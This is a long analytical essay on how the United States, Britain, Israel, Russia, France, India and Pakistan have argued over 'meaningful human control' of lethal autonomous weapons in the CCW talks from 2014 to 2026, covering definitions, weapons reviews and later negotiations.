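The argument for this is that an early judgment may be better than a late one. Planners with a week and good intelligence will often choose more wisely than a tired operator with five seconds, so a rule that required somebody to approve each shot might produce many bad approvals.

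But early judgments can become outdated. The 2018 paper itself describes an attack on an authorised target that becomes "unintended" because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire since the authorisation. A person who hears about the ceasefire can call off the attack, but a weapon out of contact would continue it. The longer a weapon operates and the more the situation changes, the more important it is for someone to renew the early judgment. The campaigners' demand for control over individual attacks would force that renewal. The directive's rule about finishing attacks on time also limits how long a weapon can act on an early judgment, but it lets the commander choose the limit.

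The United States also denied that control has value in itself. It said that control is useful only so far as it serves the aims of IHL, which are to protect civilians and regulate the use of weapons. If that is right, a weapon that spares more civilians with less control is better. In 2016 Costa Rica had given a reason to disagree when it objected to leaving decisions on life and death to amoral machines that do not die. This disagreement concerns what people owe to those they kill, so evidence about accuracy cannot settle it.

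### The law and the weapons-review proposal

The American legal position helps explain why the delegation offered procedures rather than rules. The *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015) said that no specific provision of IHL prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. The delegation argued that a weapon is generally lawful unless the law prohibits it, so its users do not have to find a rule that permits it. In the delegation's view, the Martens clause did not change this, because it prohibits no particular weapon and only recognises that customary principles apply where no specific rule does. The delegation accepted that the clause was relevant to the ethics of autonomy and might point to emerging norms. It agreed with Switzerland that delegates should keep legal and ethical questions apart.

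Austria said that weapons without meaningful human control were already unlawful. The United States could answer that Austria had shown, at most, that commanders may not use such weapons in certain ways.

The delegation said that the discussion of dignity had to take account of how armed conflict harms people's dignity whatever weapon is used. It also suggested that LAWS might make states more willing to send peacekeepers or stop atrocities when they would otherwise hesitate to risk their soldiers. Other speakers had warned that the same reduction in risk would make governments more willing to go to war. Both effects are plausible, but neither side had evidence because nobody had yet fielded LAWS.

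The United States made its main proposal early. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Meier (2014) suggested in November that talks on weapons reviews could lead to a set of best practices, which the parties might agree by consensus in time for the 2016 Review Conference. By April 2016 the parties had no such document, and Meier asked the conference only to agree to start work on one. It would describe the policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states could consider if they decided to develop LAWS or other advanced weapons, and it would not be legally binding.

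The United States had not ratified Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, but its own policy had long required legal reviews. The delegation said in 2015 that the reviewing lawyers reject a weapon if its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it belongs to a class the law specifically prohibits. None of these tests directly concerns how much control a person has over the weapon. The delegation therefore stressed in 2016 that the process it had in mind was "more than a legal review". The policy and technical parts of that process would cover human judgment, as they do in the directive.

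The proposal had advantages. States without experience of testing complex software might learn from states that had plenty. The parties could start at once, without first defining LAWS, and the work would require delegates to discuss particular weapons and uses. The NGO Article 36 (2016) counted only six states that had given even a short outline of their review procedures during the discussions.

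It also reported that civil society organisations and a small number of states doubted whether improving national reviews was the best approach at that stage. India had already objected in 2015 that talking only about transparency would legitimise the weapons. The American document was open to a similar objection, because a guide to reviewing LAWS implies that a state that follows it may build them. Meier anticipated this and said that the document "would not endorse the development of LAWS". Its text did not, but a government that had followed agreed best practices would find it easier to defend its new weapon.

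Supporters of a ban had another reason for distrust. Meier called the document an "interim step", but had said in 2015 that it was premature to decide where the talks should lead, and in a body that works by consensus, an interim step may be the last. The Netherlands also proposed a guide but wanted it to include meaningful human control, whereas the American guide would presumably have used the directive's wording.

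In 2014 the United States had proposed that states agree on a set of best practices, but by August 2018 it had retreated considerably and was sceptical even of writing them down. In its paper for the expert group that month, it argued that rapid advances could make codified practices obsolete soon after states agreed on them. It wanted states to exchange experience and carry out their own reviews instead.

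### The revised directive and policy in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Defense replaced the directive on 25 January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the old number and purpose. Scharre called it the first major policy update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive revised the policy without radically changing it. The organisation took it as a sign that the department was serious about procedures, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

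American diplomats defended the same standard in the expert group. At the March 2026 session they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Over 70 states at that session supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States replied that existing law did not require this and that fixed standards could put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored them.

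"Good faith" changes the emphasis of the American standard. An operator who sincerely trusts a machine's recommendation is acting in good faith even if she has had no time to examine it. Adding "care" may correct this, depending on how much care the situation demands. The Lieber Institute article gives a troubling example from Gaza, where Israel's Lavender system named tens of thousands of possible targets and operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each. By the reasoning of the 2018 American paper, these operators would be exercising little judgment. The article concludes that flexible standards need minimum review procedures if they are to survive a long war.

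The expert group finished its report in September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes Washington Post reporting, the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by artificial intelligence. The two delegations also struck out language requiring weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua account of the same reporting. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

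Some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, which had required since 2012 that weapons function as anticipated. A government can follow a rule at home and reject it as an international standard without contradicting itself, since it can change its own rule whenever it likes. The United States was preparing to change its directive, which President Trump had ordered the department in June 2026 to update within 90 days. By late September the department had not published a new version.

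*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported before the Review Conference in November that the United States was expected to oppose talks on a binding treaty. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for such a treaty, describes American and Russian diplomats weakening the draft mandate over the week, though it was Russia that held out against the word "negotiate". Activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

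Meanwhile, the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

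## The United Kingdom, Israel and Russia

Like the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Russia opposed a ban. Human Rights Watch names them among six countries that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and none of the three supported a new treaty in 2016. Britain promised to keep people in control of all its weapons but saw no need for new law. Israel expected any autonomous weapon to involve human judgment and wanted states to assess each one separately. Russia thought people should play a larger part as weapons became more autonomous but resisted moving to formal talks.

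This is how the three governments answered the questions combined in the phrase "meaningful human control" by the spring of 2016:

| | Must people keep control? | Is "meaningful human control" the right name? | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, over all its weapons | No, because "meaningful" is subjective | No, existing law is sufficient |
| Israel | It assumed that human judgment would go into any such weapon | It spoke of "human judgment" instead | No ban, and a step-by-step approach |
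| Russia | Yes, and more so as autonomy increases | It asked what the phrase meant | Too early even for formal talks |

### Britain's promise and the word "meaningful"

In 2011 the Ministry of Defence said in a doctrine note that it had no current intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015), a briefing for a meeting between members of parliament and the British delegation, quotes the note. According to Wareham, Britain made a broader commitment at the first Geneva meeting in May 2014, saying that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons and was committed to human oversight and meaningful human control over all weapons. She therefore listed it with Austria, Germany and Norway among the states that had stressed the importance of such control.

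In the same session Britain said that if an autonomous weapon could not comply with IHL, its unrestricted use would be unlawful, but a state might still use it in some circumstances, for example where no civilians were present. Even then, people would have to oversee it closely. Austria, by contrast, said two days later that weapons without meaningful human control violate IHL.

The phrase soon disappeared from British statements. Britain is not on Wareham's list of states that expressed interest in "meaningful human control" in April 2015. That spring the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, replied to a letter from campaigners. According to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations and belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he remained unconvinced by the principle but agreed that the government needed to "reflect on how best UK policy can be further developed and articulated".

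Tobias Ellwood, the Foreign Office minister for defence and international security, explained the government's position more fully in a May 2016 letter, which appears in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016). He wrote that people would always control British weapons, but that the government did not use the concept of "meaningful human control" in its policy or doctrine. He called deciding what is meaningful "an almost entirely subjective judgment" and said states could therefore interpret any system based on it in many ways. The government called the relationship between an operator and partly autonomous technology an "intelligent partnership".

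Removing the subjective word "meaningful" does not make the promise more precise. A government that promises only "human control" can claim to have met that promise if an operator has a few seconds to cancel an attack. "Intelligent partnership" is even less precise because it does not specify how the partners divide the work or which of them decides to attack.

It is unclear whether Britain changed its mind after 2014 or had never meant "meaningful human control" as a standard. Wareham paraphrased Britain's commitment to it rather than quoting it, so the delegate may have been using a term that was then common at the meeting. But she had good reason to count Britain as a supporter of human control, because Britain repeated its commitment to human control in every later statement.

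### Ten questions about a target

At the 2015 meeting, Britain listed ten "target validation" questions that its targeting staff work through before an attack, adding that the list was not exhaustive and the process was iterative. It said that a robot able to answer the questions and reach a targeting decision would need programming "beyond current technology and beyond even that envisaged for the future" (quoted by Wareham). Britain concluded that the process was "fundamentally based upon human judgment" and that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist".

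Air force staff planning to bomb a warehouse would want to know whether the enemy still keeps ammunition there, who lives next door, what a smaller bomb would do, and whether destroying the building still serves the commander's purpose. One answer may reopen another question. If families sleep next door, the staff may move the attack to midday, but then they have to find out whether the enemy moves the ammunition in the morning. A programmer cannot easily turn this into a checklist, because the staff have to recognise which new facts matter and what they change.

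This is a good description of how a careful military plans an attack. It also gives human control some concrete meaning without using the disputed phrase, because an investigator can ask after any attack whether somebody considered these questions and what information they relied on.

The argument is a much weaker reason not to worry about autonomous weapons. A weapon does not need to answer all ten questions to attack without human approval. Staff could answer them in advance for a type of target, such as rocket launchers in a certain stretch of desert, and leave the machine to find the launchers. People would still have done most of the work, but nobody would have validated the particular vehicle that the weapon hit. British campaigners noticed this gap and wrote to Hammond before the 2016 meeting. In the letter, which Article 36 published, they welcomed the presentation on targeting but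 asked how a weapon would remain under human control "after it has been released".

Britain had already accepted that people can make some of these judgments in advance. It told the 2015 meeting that a few of its defensive systems could operate automatically, and that a person always set the parameters. That person decides beforehand what kind of object the system may fire at. This may be enough against incoming missiles, which few other objects resemble, but Britain did not say how far it would extend this reasoning to other targets.

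The British argument also depends on a prediction about technology. If programmers learned to automate the targeting staff's work, Britain could no longer cite the ten questions as a reason to keep people in charge and would need a different one. It offered one in 2016, when it said that responsibility lies with the human operator and "flows up the chain of command". Even if a machine answered every question correctly, it would still be unclear who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

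### A weapon that understands its commander

On 12 April 2016 Britain presented a three-page working definition of a fully autonomous lethal weapon. According to Wareham's quotations, such a weapon would be "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent and direction". It would know precisely what its commander intended and, "perhaps more importantly", why. It would have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings and decide, without human oversight, to take or abort actions to reach the desired result, although a person might still be present. Britain added that the outcome could be unpredictable.

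Armies tell subordinates the commander's intent so that they can change a plan sensibly. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge so that supply trucks can cross will understand that the bridge matters less once the trucks have taken another road, while someone who knows only the order may go on fighting for it. The British definition requires a machine that can reason as the lieutenant does.

Suppose an army has a drone that patrols an area of 30 by 30 kilometres for six hours without contact with its base. Its software compares the camera picture with stored images of mobile rocket launchers and attacks any close match. The commander sends it out because launchers in the area are firing on a town. In the third hour, her own troops capture two of the launchers and start driving them away. The drone correctly identifies the vehicles as launchers and destroys them, killing the soldiers inside.

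Nobody approved that attack or could have stopped it. Under the British definition, the drone is not a LAWS because it cannot understand why its commander wanted the launchers destroyed. A machine that understood her purpose might not have attacked, so the definition excludes the drone because of the same limitation that made it dangerous. Cuba's definition and the one in the Swiss working paper would both cover it.

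Britain's promise never to develop LAWS would not prevent it from buying this drone. Its wider promise to keep all weapons under human control might, but an official could argue that the commander had control because she chose the area and the six hours. Britain would still review the drone's legality before using it. But if other governments accepted the British definition, they would have no chance to discuss the drone in Geneva, because the talks were about LAWS.

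Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a briefing circulated at the 2016 meeting, calls the British concept "narrow and futuristic". The NGO argued that the concept seemed to permit weapons that could operate without the necessary human control. It noted that the Ministry of Defence and the arms company BAE Systems were investing in Taranis, an uncrewed stealth aircraft used to test autonomous functions, including locating and engaging targets. These tests suggest that Britain would have to decide how much autonomy to allow long before a machine could understand a commander's reasons, though they do not prove that Britain meant to let the aircraft attack without an operator's approval.

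The NGO Article 36 added in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the definition made LAWS technologically infeasible for the foreseeable future and left Britain unable to contribute substantively to the international debate. The definition also makes a promise never to build LAWS easy to keep.

The high threshold identifies a real danger, since a machine that chooses its own way of achieving a commander's aim may choose one that nobody expected. The patrol drone is more predictable, so a reviewer can measure how often it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher. But that test would not have prevented the deaths in the example, because the drone identified the type of vehicle correctly. It had no information that the vehicles had changed hands, and nobody was in a position to supply it.

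### "Too soon to ban something we cannot define"

Britain gave this reason for opposing a pre-emptive ban in the same debate where it presented its definition. Ellwood's letter helps explain the remark. He wrote that states disagreed about whether a prohibition would cover existing highly automated systems, and needed to agree on a working definition before they could make substantive progress. A country that relies on automatic defences has good reason to find out whether a treaty would ban them before it agrees to negotiate one.

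The disagreement over definitions is a weaker reason for refusing to start negotiations. Gro Nystuen had told the delegates that day that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. They could also define autonomous weapons broadly and then exempt certain defensive systems, which would protect the weapons Britain was worried about. Britain's own definition also made agreement harder because it was so different from those of other governments. A British parliamentary committee later complained that it "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition", according to UNA-UK. The committee gave the government until December 2018 to align its definition with those of other states.

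Ellwood also argued that IHL and weapons reviews were sufficient, and that a new treaty might weaken IHL by suggesting it was inadequate. He added that autonomy could bring benefits, such as more precise weapons that kill fewer civilians, better disaster relief and better logistics. He argued that a ban written before anyone understood the technology might be worded so generally that it put these benefits at risk. The point about precision is serious, but disaster relief and logistics are less relevant to a ban on weapons, particularly one that used Britain's own narrow definition.

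Human Rights Watch had replied to the legal argument in 2015, telling the meeting that military lawyers had also called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary, and that those treaties had since saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Article 36 noted that Britain had taken a similar position early in the talks on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. Britain later joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, so its early opposition did not reliably predict what it would finally accept. But both weapons had already injured many civilians by the time states banned them, and Britain could fairly say that no such evidence of harm existed for LAWS.

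Article 36 probably went too far in also claiming that Britain appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. Ellwood wrote that Britain did not support the need for a treaty "now", and Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey also told the 2016 meeting that existing IHL was sufficient. In 2015 Britain also said it was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines, although earlier that week it had proposed that states be more open about their development of these systems, their doctrines and their weapons reviews.

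### Britain replaces its definition

The government kept its definition for some time. A Foreign Office official repeated it in a January 2017 letter, published in Article 36's *UK government*, and described human control as a guarantee of oversight and accountability. That year the Ministry of Defence included the definition in a new doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, which, according to UNA-UK, acknowledged that other countries and industry used different definitions. When the GGE first met, UNA-UK warned that the British threshold effectively gave "a green light" to future weapons with an unacceptably high degree of autonomy.

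In December the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2017) defended the definition in another letter. It quoted the armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, who had told parliament that the task was "absolutely to get an internationally agreed definition".

The government later dropped the language about higher intent. It now considers it unacceptable to let a weapon find, choose and attack its targets with no "context-appropriate human involvement", a change that UNA-UK welcomed. The new position applies to weapons much closer to those that engineers can build. The patrol drone would be unacceptable unless the government considered choosing the area and the six hours to be enough involvement for that context. Ellwood's objection to "meaningful" also applies to the new phrase.

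The United Kingdom also became less keen on definitions. In its 2023 statement to the GGE, *Characterization of LAWS*, it said that focusing on definitions risked "drawing arbitrary lines" without addressing compliance with IHL. It wanted states to describe the characteristics of these systems instead. The United Kingdom had sponsored a proposal with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea to work out how existing IHL applies to these systems. The sponsors expected this to show which uses of autonomy were acceptable, and to prepare the way for expert groups and the sharing of good practice.

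In a paper for the CCW parties' annual meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) called the GGE's discussions "constructive and detailed" and gave much of the credit to the chair's rolling text. This was a considerable change from 2015, when Britain doubted the value even of new guidelines. However, the GGE's mandate did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding, and the Review Conference left the question open again in November 2026.

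### Israel wants to judge each weapon separately

Israel did not speak in the opening debate of the 2014 meeting. On the third morning it asked delegates to keep an "open mind", because it was hard to foresee what technology would look like in ten to thirty years. Wareham reports that Israel called the argument that autonomous weapons could never reach certain capabilities "unfounded", and proposed that states assess each system "on case by case basis".

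Israel argued that a weapon must be able to do more in more complex surroundings, and that people can simplify those surroundings by restricting a system to certain territory, targets or tasks. They can also program it to hold its fire when the situation is unclear and wait for a person to decide. For example, software that recognises submarines might work well in a closed naval zone, while software that looks for armed men in a market might fail constantly. A ban on both would treat them alike even though the dangers are very different.

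This is a strong objection to a ban on every weapon able to select and attack a target, but a weaker one to rules on human control, because the limits Israel described are forms of human control. A treaty could require every state to restrict where a weapon operates, its targets and its tasks, and to make it wait when the situation is unclear, but Israel presented these limits as choices that a developer might make. Under case-by-case assessment, each state would decide for itself whether it had limited its weapon enough, and it would not have to tell anyone how it had reached its conclusion.

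Israel also argued that autonomous weapons might comply with IHL better than soldiers do, because they would be more predictable and have no emotions. On the opening day, Spain had noted that such weapons might be free of anger, hate and panic, but would also lack reasoning, pity and empathy. Pity can lead a soldier to spare someone he could legally shoot.

Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics within the campaign, disputed the claim about predictability in the same session, saying that autonomous systems behave probabilistically and are therefore unpredictable. Both positions could be partly right. Engineers may know that a system identifies its targets correctly 98 times out of 100, but they do not know which two it will get wrong or who will be there when it does. That figure may satisfy a commander who wants to know how a weapon performs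 on average, but she cannot use it to predict what will happen in the next attack.

### Human judgment before the attack

In the opening debate of the 2015 meeting, Israel was the only state to suggest that autonomous weapons might have benefits. It said their "prudent employment" might promote compliance with IHL. Wareham counted Israel and the United States as the only countries that explicitly kept open the possibility of acquiring such weapons, whereas Britain, Canada, France and Japan said they had no plans ever to do so.

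Two days later Israel addressed human control, noting that delegates were using various phrases for the appropriate degree of human involvement, including "meaningful human control". It did not adopt any of them. It said it was "safe to assume" that human judgment would be an integral part of introducing any LAWS, from research, programming and testing to legal review, approval and the decision to use it. In its view, the weapons "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment" but will operate as people have designed them, and the people who develop and use them are responsible for ensuring that the weapons operate lawfully.

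Like Israel, the United States held that people make a weapon's decisions before the attack. As Meier had explained that week, the United States backed this position with an approval process and technical criteria for its own officials, whereas Israel presented it as an assumption about any state that builds such weapons.

Israel's premise is true of every weapon, including landmines. People design a landmine, test it, approve it and decide where to bury it. When a farmer steps on it years later, it works as they intended, but none of their judgments concerned the farmer. Supporters of meaningful human control wanted somebody to make a judgment about the attack itself. To answer them, Israel would have needed to show that the earlier judgments are specific enough to replace that one, as they might be for a weapon that attacks only submarines in a closed naval zone.

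The statement that a weapon will operate as designed also assumes that the design is sound. Darren Ansell, one of the experts who spoke that week, listed ways software can fail: the specification may be wrong or incomplete, the code may contain errors, the tests may be inadequate, someone may use the software in an unexpected way, or an enemy may hack it. For human judgment, it matters who would notice such a failure during an attack.

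Israel (2016) answered part of this worry in its statement on weapons reviews at the third meeting. It accepted that sophisticated systems could take more resources to test, but said the goal was the same as for any weapon, namely that it "should be reliable and its operation should be predictable". It presumed that any state planning to develop LAWS would also have the resources to test them. That is plausible for a country with a large arms industry in peacetime. But a country that buys its weapons may know much less about them, and a country at war may not have time for tests even if it has the money.

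In April 2016, Britain and Israel both opposed a ban on LAWS, but they meant different machines by the term. Britain defined a LAWS as a machine that understands its commander's purpose and decides how to act on it. Israel had said that LAWS would make no decisions of their own, so what it called a LAWS would have been a highly automated weapon in British terms. Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli academic who addressed the session on ethics that week, was closer to the British definition when he spoke of the need for such weapons to "exercise discretion". Unlike his government, he also stressed the danger that leaders would go to war more readily if they thought their own forces were at less risk.

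### Israel's preference for consensus

Wareham reports that on the first day of the 2016 meeting, Israel expressly rejected a pre-emptive ban and proposed a "step-by-step approach". Its later statements changed little. At the CCW parties' annual meeting in November 2017, the week after the GGE's first session, Israel (2017) called for a "careful and incremental" approach and more attention to the possible military and humanitarian benefits. Sixteen months later, Israel (2019) put its main argument more firmly. In 2015 it had said it was safe to assume that human judgment would be part of any process to introduce LAWS, and it now said that human judgment "will always be an integral part" of that process. Israel was still describing what states will do, and it specified no consequence for a state that does otherwise.

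Israel objected when other governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In its 2024 reply to the Assembly's request for views, Israel warned that initiatives outside the CCW risked duplicating its work and fragmenting states' approaches. It praised the GGE as an inclusive forum that works by consensus. The GGE includes many more points of view than a small group of like-minded states would, but its consensus procedure also lets Israel block any rule it cannot accept, which it could not do in an Assembly vote. The November 2026 conference kept the work in the CCW, as Israel preferred.

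### Russia wants more human involvement and more time

On the opening day in 2014, Russia said that delegates were "only at the very beginning of the path" and had no definitions of "automated" or "autonomous". In the legal session it cautioned against trying to write legal definitions so early. It also made the unusual argument that IHL was designed with human beings in mind and was therefore all the more important when the weapon itself had autonomy. According to Wareham, Russia saw "no need to hurry" on the last day and wanted any further work to remain informal.

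Russia made its most substantive contribution in the legal session of April 2015, when it said that the human factor in decisions on using certain weapons "should not only be kept but also increased as the level of autonomy increases". Although people normally do less as a machine does more, the statement makes sense if one distinguishes what a machine can do from what an army lets it decide. If a drone can only hold its course, its crew must search for targets. If it can also find and rank targets, a tired operator may start to accept every suggestion, so an army might have a second officer check each one.

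On this reading, the Russian principle was stricter than the American standard, which allows people to do less wherever a machine does the job better. The Russian principle would even rule out LAWS, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself combines the most autonomy with the smallest human role in the decision. Russia did not draw that conclusion, and may have meant only that more autonomous weapons need more careful programming and testing, which would bring it close to Israel's position. But Russia referred to decisions on the use of weapons, which fits the stricter reading better.

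The next day Russia spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control" over these weapons. This commitment may be narrower than it sounds. It would clearly cover a drone that a commander can no longer control because an enemy has jammed its signal or a fault has sent it off course. But if she releases a drone knowing that it will choose its own targets, she gives up control on purpose, and the commitment might not cover that. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian speaker at the 2016 meeting, concentrated on dangers of the first kind. His list of operational risks included lost communications, jamming, interception, design failures and hacking. He also warned of arms races.

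Russia gave more weight to the Martens clause than the United States did. Russia called the clause "an integral part of customary international law" and "a very significant barrier", apparently to the development of LAWS.

### Why Russia questioned the phrase

On the last day of the 2015 meeting, Russia acknowledged "widespread interest" in keeping people involved as autonomy increased, but it still had questions about the word "meaningful" and promised to do "serious homework" on it. The only common element it found in the week's discussion was that everyone must abide by IHL.

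An earlier remark may explain Russia's reluctance. In the legal session, Russia had asked whether states could develop criteria to ensure that a weapon's technical characteristics complied with IHL. It then warned that the delegates were opening a "Pandora's box" of political bias, with states calling some of these weapons good and others bad by criteria outside IHL. Russia did not name "meaningful human control" as one of those criteria, but the phrase fits the description. No treaty contained it, and a group of governments could use it to condemn a rival's weapon that broke no existing rule. Russia seems to have worried about who would interpret the word, while Britain's complaint about subjectivity was mainly that states would interpret it differently.

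In April 2016, a year after promising to study the issue, Russia asked the meeting what meaningful human control meant and what constituted lethality. It declined to define LAWS, saying the matter was "complex". Wareham complained that Russia, like China but to a lesser extent, had spent much of the meeting reacting to other states without explaining its own policy.

When the delegates agreed on their recommendations that Friday, Russia described them as "informal" and said they would not prejudge the results of the Review Conference. It called more formal discussions "premature" because states had "divergent and conflicting positions" on what they were talking about. States did disagree, and the British and Israeli ideas of a LAWS were far apart. But Russia's position left them few ways to reach agreement. It had warned against legal definitions in 2014 and gave none of its own in 2016,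 and then it treated the lack of a common understanding as a reason not to begin the talks that might produce one. Russia did recommend that delegates discuss the Swiss working definition, so it was not against the subject altogether. It also did not block the recommendations, although a single objection would have been enough.

Russia has since become one of the firmest opponents of binding rules. In November 2025 it voted against the Austrian-led text in the General Assembly's First Committee. In September 2026 it reportedly helped remove the human review of AI-selected targets from the GGE's report. That is hard to reconcile with what it said in 2015, since having a person review a machine's targets is an obvious example of a human role that grows with autonomy.

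Two months later Russia refused to let the Review Conference commit to negotiations. The mandate it accepted requires consensus, so Russia can block any text it opposes.

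## The objection that the phrase is too vague: France, India, Pakistan and China

Several governments, including Russia, asked what "meaningful human control" meant. France called the phrase too vague, India's doubts grew from one meeting to the next, Pakistan found it confusing, and China warned delegates not to assume that everyone supported it. These governments had very different aims. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, while France thought it premature even to discuss one. Governments can stretch a vague phrase to forbid or permit almost anything, and each of the four feared a different result.

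### France prefers to talk about autonomy

In May 2014 France said that humans should remain the sole point of decision, and that a fully autonomous lethal weapon would run counter to permanent human control. Wareham therefore listed France among the states that had stressed meaningful human control. But France also said it was premature to take a definitive stand while the advantages and disadvantages of such weapons were still unclear.

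In April 2015 France said in the opening debate that the concept of meaningful human control was "too vague". The next day it acknowledged how often other delegates had referred to the concept, but repeated its objection and suggested two other subjects. According to Wareham, it said that "autonomy seems more specific" and that predictability might be "an interesting path for us to go down". France also said that it relied entirely on humans for decisions to fire and had no plans for weapons that would make those decisions themselves.

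France's proposal would have moved the discussion from the people to the machine. This has some advantages, because engineers can describe what a machine does on its own and test how predictable it is. They could, for example, run a thousand simulated patrols and count how often it does something unexpected. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an officer's control is meaningful. But the test does not establish how many unexpected actions are too many, and France itself had asked the legal experts in 2014 what "predictable" meant.

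France described LAWS in more detail at the third meeting. In Wareham's summary, such a weapon would move on land or at sea without human help, select and engage targets, and adapt to an unpredictable environment while carrying out a mission a human had given it. It would not be "entirely predictable". The French paper *Characterization of a LAWS*, which PAX quotes, also excludes remotely operated and supervised weapons because they have a human operator.

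Suppose an army sends forty armed robot vehicles to patrol a desert border. Each one finds its own route, recognises people carrying weapons and can open fire. A soldier at a distant base watches all forty on a screen and can stop any of them. If she is supervising them, they are not LAWS by the French account, and a treaty on LAWS would not apply to them. If forty are too many for one person to supervise, France would have to say how many she could manage and what she would need to see. The same questions made "meaningful human control" seem vague, so the word "supervised" in the French account has the same difficulty.

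The account narrows the subject in other ways too. If a weapon must have every feature on France's list, a fixed gun with the same software as the border vehicles is not a LAWS, because it cannot move. A highly predictable weapon that chooses its own targets might not be one either. The account also made France's promise of restraint easier to keep. France said in 2016 that it could not consider developing or using LAWS unless they could respect IHL in a complex environment, and it would be hard for a weapon that is unpredictable by definition to meet that condition.

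France never stated its concern outright, but its repeated requests for more time suggest that it did not want to renounce a technology before it could judge its value. In 2015 it said that it was "too early to say" whether LAWS would comply with IHL, because much would depend on where armies used them. France showed little sign of badly wanting the weapons. Olivier Madiot, a French lieutenant colonel who addressed the 2014 meeting in his personal capacity, expected them to be expensive and thought armies very unlikely to use them in populated areas, where soldiers need contact with the inhabitants.

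### India and the framing of the debate

On the first morning in 2014, Wareham reports, India said the way delegates framed the debate was vitally important, even at such an early stage, because it would affect the outcome. It also remarked that some countries involved in developing autonomous weapons were active supporters of the CCW, which "leads to interesting questions". On the last day it called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion. Only India and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse the concept at that meeting. The United States later complained that the term was subjective.

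The order in which delegates ask questions can influence their answers. Delegates who begin by asking how much human control an autonomous weapon needs have partly accepted that states may own one if there is enough control. If they begin by asking whether states should have such weapons at all, they may never discuss the details of control. India also wanted delegates to ask how the spread of these weapons would affect international security.

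India's ambassador set out this concern at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014. In *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma Permanent Representative of India*, Varma (2014) asked for stronger controls on armed conflict that would neither "widen the technology gap amongst states" nor encourage governments to use force just because one side could expect fewer casualties. Requiring human control does little to prevent either. If one country attacks with machines and the other defends itself with soldiers, only the second country's people die, however carefully an officer supervises each attack.

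In April 2015 India told the meeting that its doubts had "deepened". It said that meaningful human control was not a stand-alone idea and that the term's meaning, purpose and implications were unclear. Three days later Varma (2015), in *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, said he was not sure that anyone could distinguish between "oversight, review, control or judgement", or say how they would apply to a weapon from its conception to its use.

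Switzerland had said that week that adjectives such as "meaningful" had no meaning by themselves. India's objection went further because it also applied to the noun, "control". A lawyer reviews a weapon's design, a general approves its deployment, an operator watches it on a screen and a commander judges whether the target is worth attacking. The delegates had not agreed which of these people exercises control, and replacing "meaningful" with "effective" or "appropriate" would not have settled that.

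India was just as suspicious of the definitions other governments offered in 2016. It declined to give one and called theirs "self-serving", saying they were meant to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons (Wareham). It named no country, but both kinds of definition appeared at the meeting. The British definition left out nearly everything engineers could build, while definitions based on a lack of meaningful human control made a prohibition seem to follow almost automatically.

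*Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016) describes one camp of delegations that insisted on a definition before any discussion. As a smaller first step, India proposed defining the scope of the discussion by reference to the CCW's objectives and purposes. This might have delayed the argument over which weapons to ban, but delegates would still have needed some idea of what they were discussing. India was right that governments tend to propose definitions that suit them, but by proposing none, it left the drafting to the governments whose motives it distrusted.

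### Pakistan fears a substitute for a ban

On the last day of the 2014 meeting, Pakistan said that the "vague" notion of meaningful human control was unsatisfactory if others saw it as an alternative to prohibition. Pakistan wanted "clear and common rules with no uncertainty". It also rejected weapons reviews as a solution, because each state carries out its own and the problem concerned all states.

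Pakistan's reasons had much to do with security. Wareham records it warning of "one-sided killing" and an "unchecked" robotic arms race, and saying that a state's countermeasures might include nuclear weapons. This is plausible, because a government that has no enemy soldiers on the battlefield to threaten may threaten something much worse. As with India's concern about casualties, human control over each attack would not remove this danger. Before the Review Conference of December 2016, Pakistan also asked states developing autonomous weapons to place an immediate moratorium on producing them.

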